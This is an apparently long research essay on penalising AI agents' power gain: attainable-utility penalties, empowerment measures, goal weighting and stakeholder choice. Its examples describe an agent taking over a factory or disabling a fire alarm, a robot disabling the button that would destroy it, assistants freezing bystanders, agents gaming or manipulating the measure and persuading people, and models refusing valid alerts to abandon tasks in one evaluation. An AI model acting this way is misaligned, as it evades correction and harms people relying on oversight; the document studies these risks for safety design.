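The ratio of the catastrophic plan's penalty to the useful plan's penalty has to be larger than the ratio of their rewards. Turner has proved a similar condition for agents with many plans. When that condition holds, designers can start with a very high λ and lower it gradually, with a safe margin between the first useful plan and the first catastrophic one.

Here is an example with made-up numbers, for an agent that manages a factory's stock:

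| Plan | Reward | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Order stock in the usual way | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Take over every system in the factory | 1 | 0.9 |
| Order stock, and disable the fire alarm to avoid interruptions | 0.51 | 0.0101 |

A takeover doubles the reward but has 90 times the penalty. If these were the only risks, any λ between about 0.6 and 50 would work. Some λ would still work even if the designers made large mistakes in the weights. If every goal's weight were off by up to a factor of six in either direction, the ratio of the two penalties would change by at most a factor of 36, so it would still be at least 2.5, above the 2 required. People who disagreed quite strongly about the weights could therefore agree that the penalty ruled out a takeover.

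The defence fails for the third plan. Disabling the alarm raises the reward by 2 percent and the penalty by only 1 percent, because very few goals depend on the alarm. The penalty would outweigh the gain from disabling the alarm only at a λ above 100, but at any λ above 50 the agent stops ordering stock. The designers could fix this by giving the alarm goals more weight, but they would have to know that the alarm is important. With a hundred times as much weight on those goals, disabling the alarm would add 0.01 to the penalty instead of 0.0001, and any λ between 1 and 50 would work.

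Sampling more goals wouldn't have the same effect. Suppose control of the alarm helps with one goal in a thousand. A small sample will usually include no such goal. A random sample of a million will include about a thousand, but the average penalty will still be only a thousandth of what it would be if every goal gained as much. A larger sample estimates the average more accurately, but the average stays low because the goal distribution gives so little weight to goals that the alarm helps with.

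Even broad gains can be hard to detect if the agent is already very capable. If it can achieve 95 percent of the maximum for every goal, a takeover can raise its attainable utility by at most 5 percentage points. Turner thinks the step from 90 to 99 percent probably involves taking power away from people, while an agent could get from 50 to 90 percent just by being more useful to its designers. If so, a penalty based on the size of the increase would penalize the more dangerous step less.

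The value of this defence therefore depends on what we want to prevent. Taking over a country would probably require money, computing power and protection from shutdown, all of which are useful for many other purposes, but letting a building burn down might require control of only one alarm.

### Can a penalty be neutral, safe and useful?

When Krakovna told AXRP that a useful impact measure probably has to take account of human values, she credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah has argued that it is hard to meet three demands at once:

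- Objectivity: the measure doesn't depend on human values.
- Safety: it prevents any catastrophic outcome.
- Usefulness: the agent can still do useful things.

Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easier to get than all three. For example, a penalty so large that the agent never acts is objective and about as safe as doing nothing, but it makes the agent useless. Shah complained that people proposing impact measures had concentrated on objectivity and safety and usually said little about usefulness. He predicted a strong trade-off among the three but did not prove it.

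One reason to expect a trade-off is that useful work changes so many other things. An answer to the forum question *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* gives the example of a computer doing something important. Its heat moves particles in the air, which changes later weather. People wait for a program to finish or take a different route through traffic, so they meet different people and have different children. If a measure counts all of these differences, every useful action has an enormous impact, and if it ignores them, somebody has decided that they don't matter. According to the answer, the measure would need to describe the world in nearly the same terms people use to judge how good it is.

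Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, would reject the assumption that impact is about how much the world changes, as the title of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) suggests. AUP penalises a change in the weather only if it affects how well the agent could achieve an auxiliary goal. If the auxiliary goals are about vases and cleaning, this excludes many irrelevant changes. But if each goal gives a random reward to every detailed state of the world, a change in the weather affects how well the agent could achieve nearly every goal.

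Turner did suggest in a forum comment, with low confidence, that designers of impact measures might have to "choose two" of three things: a large effect, no ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. An ontology here is a fixed list of the kinds of things that make up the world, and it determines how finely we describe outcomes. He thought AUP could produce small good effects without an ontology or information about human values. He also thought an agent with an ontology might have large good effects while avoiding catastrophe, without many assumptions about what people want.

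Turner's list differs from Shah's mainly in what the agent must accomplish. An agent with small good effects would meet Shah's requirement of usefulness, at least on a generous reading, but it wouldn't have the large effect that Turner's list requires. Turner's claim that AUP needs no ontology is harder to accept. Discussing Armstrong's bucket, he said AUP doesn't need to consider molecules, because in realistic settings the goals are about the agent's sensory inputs. Krakovna answered that a measure with no access to human preferences can't guarantee that its description of the world distinguishes a valuable bucket from a worthless one. If the agent's sensors can't detect salt, a measure based on their inputs can't make that distinction for the industrial bucket.

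Evan Hubinger, who doubted Turner's early hopes for such measures, goes further than Shah. He thinks a measure strong enough to make up for a badly written objective would have to capture nearly everything people care about, and he doesn't see what designers would then gain from it. The factory example suggests that this is too pessimistic about takeovers, since the penalty ruled one out for a wide range of weights and the agent still did its job. But Shah's demand for safety covers any catastrophe, including a fire that nobody hears about. A nearly neutral penalty might meet all three demands if safety means only preventing the agent from gaining very broad power, but if safety also includes narrow dangers, someone has to tell the agent which ones matter.

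### Penalising gains in the agent's own goal

Turner also proposed a way to avoid choosing auxiliary goals. An agent usually wants power because power helps it achieve its own goal, so he suggests penalising increases in its ability to achieve that goal. He argues that the designers already know the goal because they wrote the reward function.

This version ignores losses, since an agent has its own reasons to avoid becoming less able to achieve its goal. It also ignores the reward the agent collects immediately, so that the agent can do its work without paying for it. With V for the agent's attainable utility for its own goal, the penalty on an action is

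λ × (V after the action − V after waiting) / (V now − value of waiting now),

or zero if the action doesn't raise V. The value of waiting now is the most the agent could earn if it waited for one step and then did its best. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the cost of waiting, and dividing by it keeps the penalty noticeable even when an already capable agent makes a small gain.

For the robot with one key, waiting is worth 0, painting earns 1 and switching off the alarm earns 0.1. Suppose the robot earns nothing for opening a door and collects its reward at the next step. The penalty is then λ for opening the paint room and 0.1λ for opening the alarm room. After the penalty, painting earns 1 − λ and switching off the alarm earns a tenth as much. The robot paints the crate when λ is below 1 and waits when it is above 1. It no longer switches to the alarm as λ rises, because the penalty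 for opening each door is proportional to what the robot would gain from it.

But this also means that the penalty can't correct a bad choice of door. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 2 for switching off the alarm. By the same calculation, the alarm earns 2 − λ and painting earns 1 − λ/2, which is always half as much. The robot switches off the alarm at any λ below 2. Turner wants the penalty to stop longer plans, in which the agent first becomes much more capable and then uses its new abilities. He relies on a conjecture that an agent without a malicious goal has a reason to cause a catastrophe only if doing so makes it more able to achieve its goal.

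There is a little evidence that the proposal helps. In the off-switch gridworld, the simplest learned version of AUP resisted correction at any λ up to 1. Turner found that the own-goal version resisted it only if λ was 0.125 or less. He left open whether the own-goal version would encourage mild behaviour in richer environments.

The own-goal version detects some narrow gains that a penalty based on random goals would miss. If controlling a single alarm makes the agent much better at its task, the penalty is high, even though few other goals would benefit. But this version loses AUP's protection against side effects. Breaking a vase doesn't help a robot whose only goal is to get a red crate, so the robot receives no penalty for breaking it.

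Turner says the only arbitrary choice left is what counts as doing nothing. He thinks even a randomly selected action would be fine, unless it systematically helped the agent achieve its goal. But the designers still have to choose λ, and the agent's model of the world still determines which changes it can predict. The measure also now depends completely on one goal, and the designers may have specified that goal badly. If training has given the agent a different goal from the one in the reward function, the penalty measures its ability to achieve a goal it isn't pursuing. Turner and his critics also recognise that a sufficiently capable agent might find ways to keep its measured power low while its real influence grows, and removing the auxiliary goals doesn't fully solve this.

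### Measuring the spread instead of the average

Hubinger sees a better use for the mathematics of AUP. He would like to divide an AI system into a procedure for achieving goals and the goal it is given. If the procedure serves every goal equally well, overseers can concentrate on checking the goal, and letting many people use the same system for different purposes would be safer. For instance, if the procedure were much better at making money than at anything harder to specify, people who mainly wanted money would gain resources at everyone else's expense.

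His test calculates how much better each goal does with the procedure than with doing nothing, and then takes the standard deviation of these gains, which measures how far they spread around their average. A spread of zero means that every goal gains the same amount. Suppose two procedures serve three goals:

| | Gain for goal A | Gain for goal B | Gain for goal C | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
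| First procedure | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Second procedure | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.2 |

AUP's penalty adds up the sizes of the changes, so it would treat the two procedures alike. Hubinger's test shows that the second procedure serves only one of the goals. Unlike AUP, the test also keeps the signs of the changes, because helping one goal by 3 and harming another by 3 is not neutral between them.

The spread is more sensitive than the average to the narrow gains that cause trouble for AUP. If an ability raises attainable utility by 1 for one goal in a thousand, the average gain is 0.001 but the spread is about 0.03. The test can't replace a limit on power, however, because a procedure that gave its user complete control of the world would have a spread of zero if it served every possible goal equally well.

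It also needs a set of goals, and Hubinger listed removing this requirement as future work. The gains must be in comparable units, as in AUP. One reader raised the further problem that some goals are much easier to advance than others. Any competent procedure can produce more paperclips, but none can produce a perpetual motion machine, so a set containing both goals will make every competent procedure look biased.

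Leaving goals out can have the opposite effect. Suppose a program can paint the crate any colour but can't control the alarm. It gains 1 on each of the three colour goals, so its spread is zero and it appears perfectly neutral. If we add one goal for the alarm being on and another for it being off, the gains are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the spread rises to 0.49.

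## If some choice is unavoidable, how should the goals or dimensions be chosen?

Designers who have to choose goals can at least do it openly, so that others can argue with the choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) is the most explicit attempt. It proposes an objective for AI systems to protect and increase people's power, and derives its measure of that power from axioms, so anyone who dislikes the result can look for the assumption responsible.

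### Counting the goals a person could attain

In this measure, a goal is a set of states. For example, the goal "the crate is painted" contains every state in which the crate has paint on it. For each goal in a chosen family, the AI system estimates how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried, using a model of how people behave and make mistakes. The person's capability for the goal, C, is this probability, with later successes counting for less. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the person has no chance of reaching it. The system does not guess which goal the person really has.

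Heitzig and Potham put one condition on the goal family, coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. They then state seven axioms for combining a person's capabilities into a single score, I.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| I1, neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goal has which capability |
| I2 | The score rises continuously with each capability |
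| I3, independence | A goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher |
| I4 | Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing |
| I5, reliability | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score |
| I6, delay | Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change the ranking |
| I7, composition | If two situations don't interact and each goal combines one goal from each, the scores add up |

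The first four axioms imply that the score depends on a sum with one term per goal, and that the same function turns each capability into its term. I5 makes this function curve upwards, so two goals with a capability of 1/2 add less than one certain goal. I6 leaves only powers of the capability, C^ζ, with ζ above 1. (A logarithm would also survive discounting, but it has no value for a goal with zero capability.) I7 settles the last step. When someone pursues two unrelated goals at once, the chances of success multiply, so the sums multiply too, and a logarithm turns that product back into a sum. The result is

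I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

For example, someone who controls a lamp with two settings and a heater with three can attain six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 2 + log₂ 3.

The axioms don't fix the exponent ζ, which determines how much reliability matters relative to variety. Suppose one arrangement lets a person attain either of two goals for certain, and another lets them attain any of five goals with probability 1/2. The sums are 2 and 5 × (1/2)^ζ, so the second arrangement scores higher if ζ is below about 1.32 and lower if ζ is above it.

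Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. If a person has full control over k outcomes, the score is log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ is 2. This symmetry requires negative scores, but coverage rules them out because the present state always belongs to some goal, so the sum is always at least 1.

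The exponent ζ also affects how many options the system would offer someone. A longer menu covers more goals but makes mistakes more likely. If the person picks the intended option about 20 times as often as any particular wrong one, the best length by Heitzig and Potham's formula is about 38 options when ζ is 1.5, 19 when it is 2, and nine or ten when it is 3.

I5 is also a judgement about what matters. Suppose someone can get to work with probability 0.6 and to a doctor with probability 0.4. Changing these to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the sum of squares from 0.52 to 0.68, so the person's measured power rises, however ill they are.

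### What equal treatment of goals leaves open

Neutrality applies only to goals already in the family. Suppose the robot can open one of its two rooms for a person, who then makes the choice inside. We count each outcome as a goal, add one goal for the present state, and ignore discounting. The paint room has three outcomes and scores log₂(1 + 3) = 2 bits, while the alarm room has two and scores log₂(1 + 2) ≈ 1.58 bits. If we instead count "crate painted" as a single goal, the paint room scores only 1 bit and the alarm room ranks first. Splitting one attainable goal into several attainable ones raises the score, even though the person can do nothing new.

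Splitting a goal can also lower the score. If a machine picks the colour at random, the person can be certain of getting a painted crate but has only a one-in-three chance of getting any particular colour. The single goal of a painted crate adds 1 to the sum, while the three separate colour goals add 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. A measure can reasonably reflect the person's lack of control over the colour, but someone first has to decide whether colour should count.

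Goals also differ in breadth, which determines whether the veto (two colours at 1/2 each) or the boost (one colour at 3/5) scores higher, even when the set of goals treats all colours alike. If the goals are "red", "green" and "blue", the boost scores higher because it attains each goal with probability 3/5, compared with 1/2 for the veto. If the goals are "anything but red", "anything but green" and "anything but blue", the veto scores higher because it attains each goal for certain, while the boost attains each with probability 4/5.

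Coverage does little to narrow the choice. Suppose the family of goals is "red", "green", "blue" and "unpainted". Every state of the building falls under one of these goals, whatever the alarm is doing, so the family meets the coverage condition. But a system that used this family could take away everyone's control of the alarm without lowering anyone's score.

Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the goals from large language models, which contain a lot of information about what people generally want. This would require statistical data about human goals, without data about any particular person's. It would probably do better than random rewards at including the fire alarm, since people write about fires. But every goal on the resulting list would count equally, so if the model produced forty goals about holiday destinations and one about getting medical treatment, holidays would have forty times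 the weight of treatment.

They also suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns what a person wants and weights the goals accordingly. Depending on how fast it learns, it would fall somewhere between a system that keeps all options open and an ordinary assistant. Weights can also prevent the distortion caused by splitting one goal into several. If "crate painted" has a weight of 1 and each colour inherits a third of it, someone who can attain all three colours gets the same score whether the goal is split or not. Weighting gives up neutrality and brings back the guesswork about people's goals that Heitzig and Potham set out to avoid. Even so, a designer can inspect and correct an explicit weight on the alarm much more easily than an implicit one set by the length of a list.

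Equal weights also affect shutdown. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simplified models, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if they used the button. Anyone who thinks people's ability to destroy an AI system should take priority over their other abilities would have to give that ability extra weight.

### Turning every state into a goal

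In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the measure, and that someone could manipulate the family. They therefore offer a version without a separate family, in which each state in the system's model of the world is a goal. If the model branches like a tree, so that no two paths lead to the same state, we can calculate the score step by step:

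2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′).

The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already reached. The sum covers every possible next state s′, and p(s′) is the person's chance of reaching s′ if they aim for it.

This moves the choice into the world model. With γ close to 1, the recursion gives the paint room 2 bits if the model has a state for each colour and 1 bit if it has a single state for a painted crate. The alarm room gets 1.58 bits in both cases, so the ranking still reverses. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had themselves rejected single-state goals, partly because they "would not behave well under world model refinements".

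The version can also give a high score to someone who has no control over what happens. Suppose a prisoner can do nothing except watch a clock count down through seven steps. Each step is a new state that the prisoner is certain to reach, so the score is close to log₂ 8, or 3 bits, the same as for someone free to choose any one of seven final outcomes. A clock with fourteen steps would raise the prisoner's score to 3.9 bits. This happens because capability is the chance that a goal comes about when the person pursues it, even if it would have come about anyway. One could count only the difference the person makes, but this requires a baseline, and baselines changed the ranking of the rooms when we applied AUP to them.

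### Whose power counts?

An assistant that raises people's empowerment needs no list of goals, though it does need a list of the people to empower. Heitzig and Potham describe two early methods. Du and colleagues (2020) estimated a person's empowerment from how widely the final states varied when the person acted at random, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to approximate empowerment. As we saw, such an assistant may offer a board of useless switches instead of open doors.

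In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. For contrast, they trained other assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

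| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses power when the assistant raises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses power when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody had told the assistants to harm the bystander. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box alone because moving it would not have helped the user. This second case counts as harm if the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box, but not if the baseline is an assistant that does nothing.

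The assistants that ignored goals did much less damage when they had the power to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The user's empowerment was calculated on the assumption that the bystander moved at random, so an assistant that ignored goals gained less from freezing the bystander. This is a point in favour of the goal-free measure, but it depends on a modelling assumption that the designers could easily have made differently.

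Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of cases and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see "no ground truth" about whom to prioritise.

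Heitzig and Potham give more protection to people with little power. They combine individual scores as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. Suppose one plan gives the user 5 bits and the bystander none, while another gives each of them 2 bits. Adding the scores favours the first plan, 5 to 4. With ξ at 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the first plan about −0.04 and the second plan 1, so it favours the equal split. If ξ is 2, taking away one person's last bit is never worth it for the sake of three others who start with 1 bit each, however much they gain. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong protection may seem extreme.

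Under a rule like this, how goals are divided also affects fairness between people. If the model splits each of one person's attainable goals in two, that person's score rises by about one bit. The person then looks more powerful, so the AI system helps them less.

### Naming the kinds of power

Researchers who test AI systems often list the kinds of power they look for. In MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text adventure games by Pan and colleagues, an agent's power has four parts: physical energy in watts, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) gives the score as the plain sum of the four, averaged over several games.

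The sum has no explicit weights, but the choice of units implicitly weights the dimensions. Suppose a choice gives an agent 50 dollars but reduces its social influence by 10 points. Its power rises by 40 if we count money in dollars and falls by 9.95 if we count it in thousands of dollars.

Percentages avoid this problem within a single domain. *PropensityBench* (2025) varies how strongly a scenario tempts a model to seek power. One of its scales is the share of an organisation's data within reach, from under 5 percent to nearly all. But a percentage counts all data equally, even though a few percent might include everyone's medical records. Percentages also don't establish how much data is worth the same as a given amount of money.

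Leaving a dimension off a list can matter more than how the rest are weighted. In their Linux tests, Azarm and colleagues looked for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, greater autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment. Modifying the environment was the most common, at about 2.4 percent. They also sent the models security alerts with a valid code, telling them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, usually saying they were attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs.

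Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals as "resistance to goal modification" and left them out of the power-seeking score. That score was about 1 percent of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5 percent for GPT-5.2. Their own definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight, so another team might reasonably have counted the refusals and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. Newer models have since replaced both models, but evaluators still have to choose what to include.

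Choosing a list of goals or dimensions also means choosing whose power to measure. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power, but not how much the model seeks power for itself. A model could therefore look safe on *PowerBench* and dangerous on a test of its own power-seeking, or the reverse.

The alternative is to avoid naming domains. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies empowerment to agents built on language models, and its estimates correlate strongly with how well the agents perform their tasks. The estimates are therefore useful for measuring general ability, but less helpful for a safeguard, which should distinguish an agent that is good at its job from one that is gaining control of something dangerous.

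Named domains seem the better choice for that purpose, mainly because readers can see what they leave out. If designers list money, computing power and access to rooms, the robot gains one room whichever door it opens, so the paint room and the alarm room count the same. Anyone who reads the list can see that safety equipment is missing. That omission would be much harder to find in thirty random reward functions or an autoencoder's single number.

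### Using several weightings at once

Designers who can't settle on one set of weights could use several. Under an agreement rule, the agent acts only if its plan beats waiting under every weighting. Under a worst-case rule, it picks the plan whose lowest score across the weightings is highest.

Take the robot whose faulty reward function gives 1 for painting the crate and 0.1 for switching off the alarm. One group of designers gives each of the three colour goals a weight of 1 and each of the two alarm goals a weight of 0.1. Another group swaps these weights. With the penalty weight λ at 0.4, the robot's rewards after the penalty are:

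| Plan | Colours weighted more | Alarm weighted more | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the crate | −0.2 | 0.88 | −0.2 | 0.34 |
| Switch off the alarm | 0.02 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.34 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first group's weights alone, the robot would again switch off the alarm. Under the agreement rule it waits, because each of the other plans does worse than waiting under one of the weightings. It also waits under the worst-case rule. Waiting is better than the dangerous mistake of switching off the alarm, but it leaves the crate unpainted, although painting it was harmless and the average of the two weightings favours it. Lowering λ to 0.3 would solve the problem here, since painting would then beat waiting under both weightings.

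The two rules differ when more than one plan is acceptable. Suppose plan A scores 5 under one weighting and 1 under the other, while plan B scores 2 under both. Both plans beat waiting, but the weightings rank them in opposite orders, so agreement can't settle which to choose. The worst-case rule picks B. But if we triple every score under the second weighting, which only changes its units, A scores 5 and 3, B scores 2 and 6, and the rule picks A. The worst-case rule always gives an answer but requires a common scale for the weightings, while agreement requires only that each weighting rank the plans.

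Someone must also decide which weightings to include. Under the agreement rule, a plan must pass under every included weighting, so any one of them can block it. If a useful plan has a 90 percent chance of passing under each weighting, independently of the others, it has a 35 percent chance of passing under all ten of ten weightings and a 12 percent chance of passing under all twenty of twenty. If designers included every possible weighting, a single goal could block any plan that affected it, much as a single goal can prevent a ranking under the inclusion order. The rule is useful only if designers leave some weightings out, and leaving one out is a judgement that it shouldn't be able to block a plan.

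In undecided cases, the agent could ask a person. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives a system some reason to do this, because people who can correct a mistaken order are more likely to get what they want. In one example, where a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and delays matter only slightly, the system asks for confirmation once before it acts. But asking takes time, and if the building is already on fire, an agent that waits until all the weightings agree may do more harm than one that acts on their average.

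### Can the people affected decide?

Perhaps the people whom the measure affects should make the choice. Many philosophers of measurement now take this view of value-laden quantities such as well-being. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge 2025) describes two examples. The UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public "What matters to you?" and consulted the answers when it chose between measures of well-being. In another project, employees and beneficiaries of a British charity helped to define well-being and choose the survey questions.

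These procedures don't settle who should have a say. Some philosophers would give priority to the people who use a measure or are described by it, while others would follow the values of the general public. For the robot's building, this might mean asking only the people who work there, or also asking the neighbours and the fire service.

Ohnesorge raises the deeper objection that a measure built around people's values may not be a good measurement. His example is the size of earthquakes. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with signs that ordinary people could recognise, such as "general panic". Residents sent in reports, and the resulting maps helped identify dangerous areas. But nobody could show that the step from level III to level V was the same size as the step from V to VII, so subtracting one level from another made little sense.

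Seismologists later developed scales on which differences between values are meaningful, but only by changing what they meant by the size of an earthquake. Charles Richter's magnitude scale of 1935, and Keiiti Aki's later moment scale, give each earthquake a single number that reflects what happened at its source. These scales work well across regions and instruments, but residents can't use them to learn how badly their own street will shake. Seismologists eventually had to return to collecting reports from the public to make progress in reducing the risks. Ohnesorge concludes that we may often have to choose between a scientifically successful scale and one that serves the people concerned.

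A penalty on power appears to need the more demanding kind of scale, because it adds up changes in power and subtracts the total from a reward. Researchers have no such scale for power. POWER and empowerment can rank the same two rooms differently, and no independent test shows which is right. Even a scale that passed scientific tests might measure something other than what people fear.

Still, the objection is weaker here than it is for earthquakes. Ohnesorge relies on a single historical case, and designers who penalise power don't have to discover a natural quantity. They can set weights much as a legislature sets fines. Fines for speeding and pollution are both amounts of money, but that doesn't mean the two offences share a common quantity. The fines only need to discourage the right things to the right degree, and the people affected are well placed to judge whether they do. On this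 view, a penalty on power is a policy, and its designers shouldn't present it as a neutral measurement.

The people affected may not agree on which goals or dimensions should count. Economists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about capabilities, the things that people are really able to do and be. Amartya Sen, who developed the idea, has declined to fix one list of capabilities for every purpose and wants public discussion to settle what to include. Martha Nussbaum has defended a list of ten, including life, bodily health and control over one's environment. Heitzig and Potham take inspiration from Sen but consider such a list difficult to compile, which is one reason they rely on the structure of the system's model instead. However, their measure still needs a list of goals or states, so people can disagree about what belongs on that list too.

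People can agree on a safeguard without agreeing on how to weight every goal or dimension. Those who disagree about how much worship, travel and gardening matter might readily agree that an AI system should face a large penalty for gaining control of fire alarms, medical supplies or its own off switch. They can leave the remaining weights rough, because an imprecise weight on something like the colour of a crate does little harm.

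### When the agent can influence the measure

However people choose the goals, a capable agent may try to change them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising people's capability to attain goals can manipulate the choice of its own goal family. Heitzig and Potham similarly worry about "wishful thinking", in which training produces a model of the world or a set of goals that is convenient but inaccurate.

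Splitting goals into trivial variations raises the formula's score. Suppose a person can attain four goals for certain, and ignore the goal for the present state. The score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Teaching the person a fifth skill raises it to 2.32 bits. Replacing each of the four goals with eight trivial variations raises it to 5 bits, although the person can't do anything new. A robot with any control over the list of goals could therefore raise the score far more by editing the list than by teaching the person.

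Designers can prevent this by fixing the list of goals before they deploy the robot and letting only people revise it. But if the robot also learns weights for the goals from a person's behaviour, it can still influence the weights by influencing the person. Suppose someone cares equally about having a tidy room, which the robot can guarantee, and learning a piano piece, for which the person's capability is 0.2. With ζ at 2, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52. Good lessons might raise the piano capability to 0.6 and the sum to 0.68. If the robot instead persuades the person to care mostly about tidiness, changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum rises to about 0.90. Fixed weights would remove this incentive, but then the robot couldn't respond when people really do change their minds.

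Even when both the list and the weights are fixed, an agent may still find ways to exploit the score. Heitzig and Potham note that their system might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them attain more goals. They recommend maximising the score only loosely, because it will "almost certainly miss" some important aspects of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are more cautious about a related score, which they calculate from records of how people use a system. They would use it to monitor the system but not to train it, because rewarding a system for its score corrupts the score as a measurement. When the score is used only for monitoring, an agent has less reason to exploit gaps in the list, and people can fill the gaps they notice. A penalty on power lacks this advantage because it makes the agent's reward depend directly on the score.
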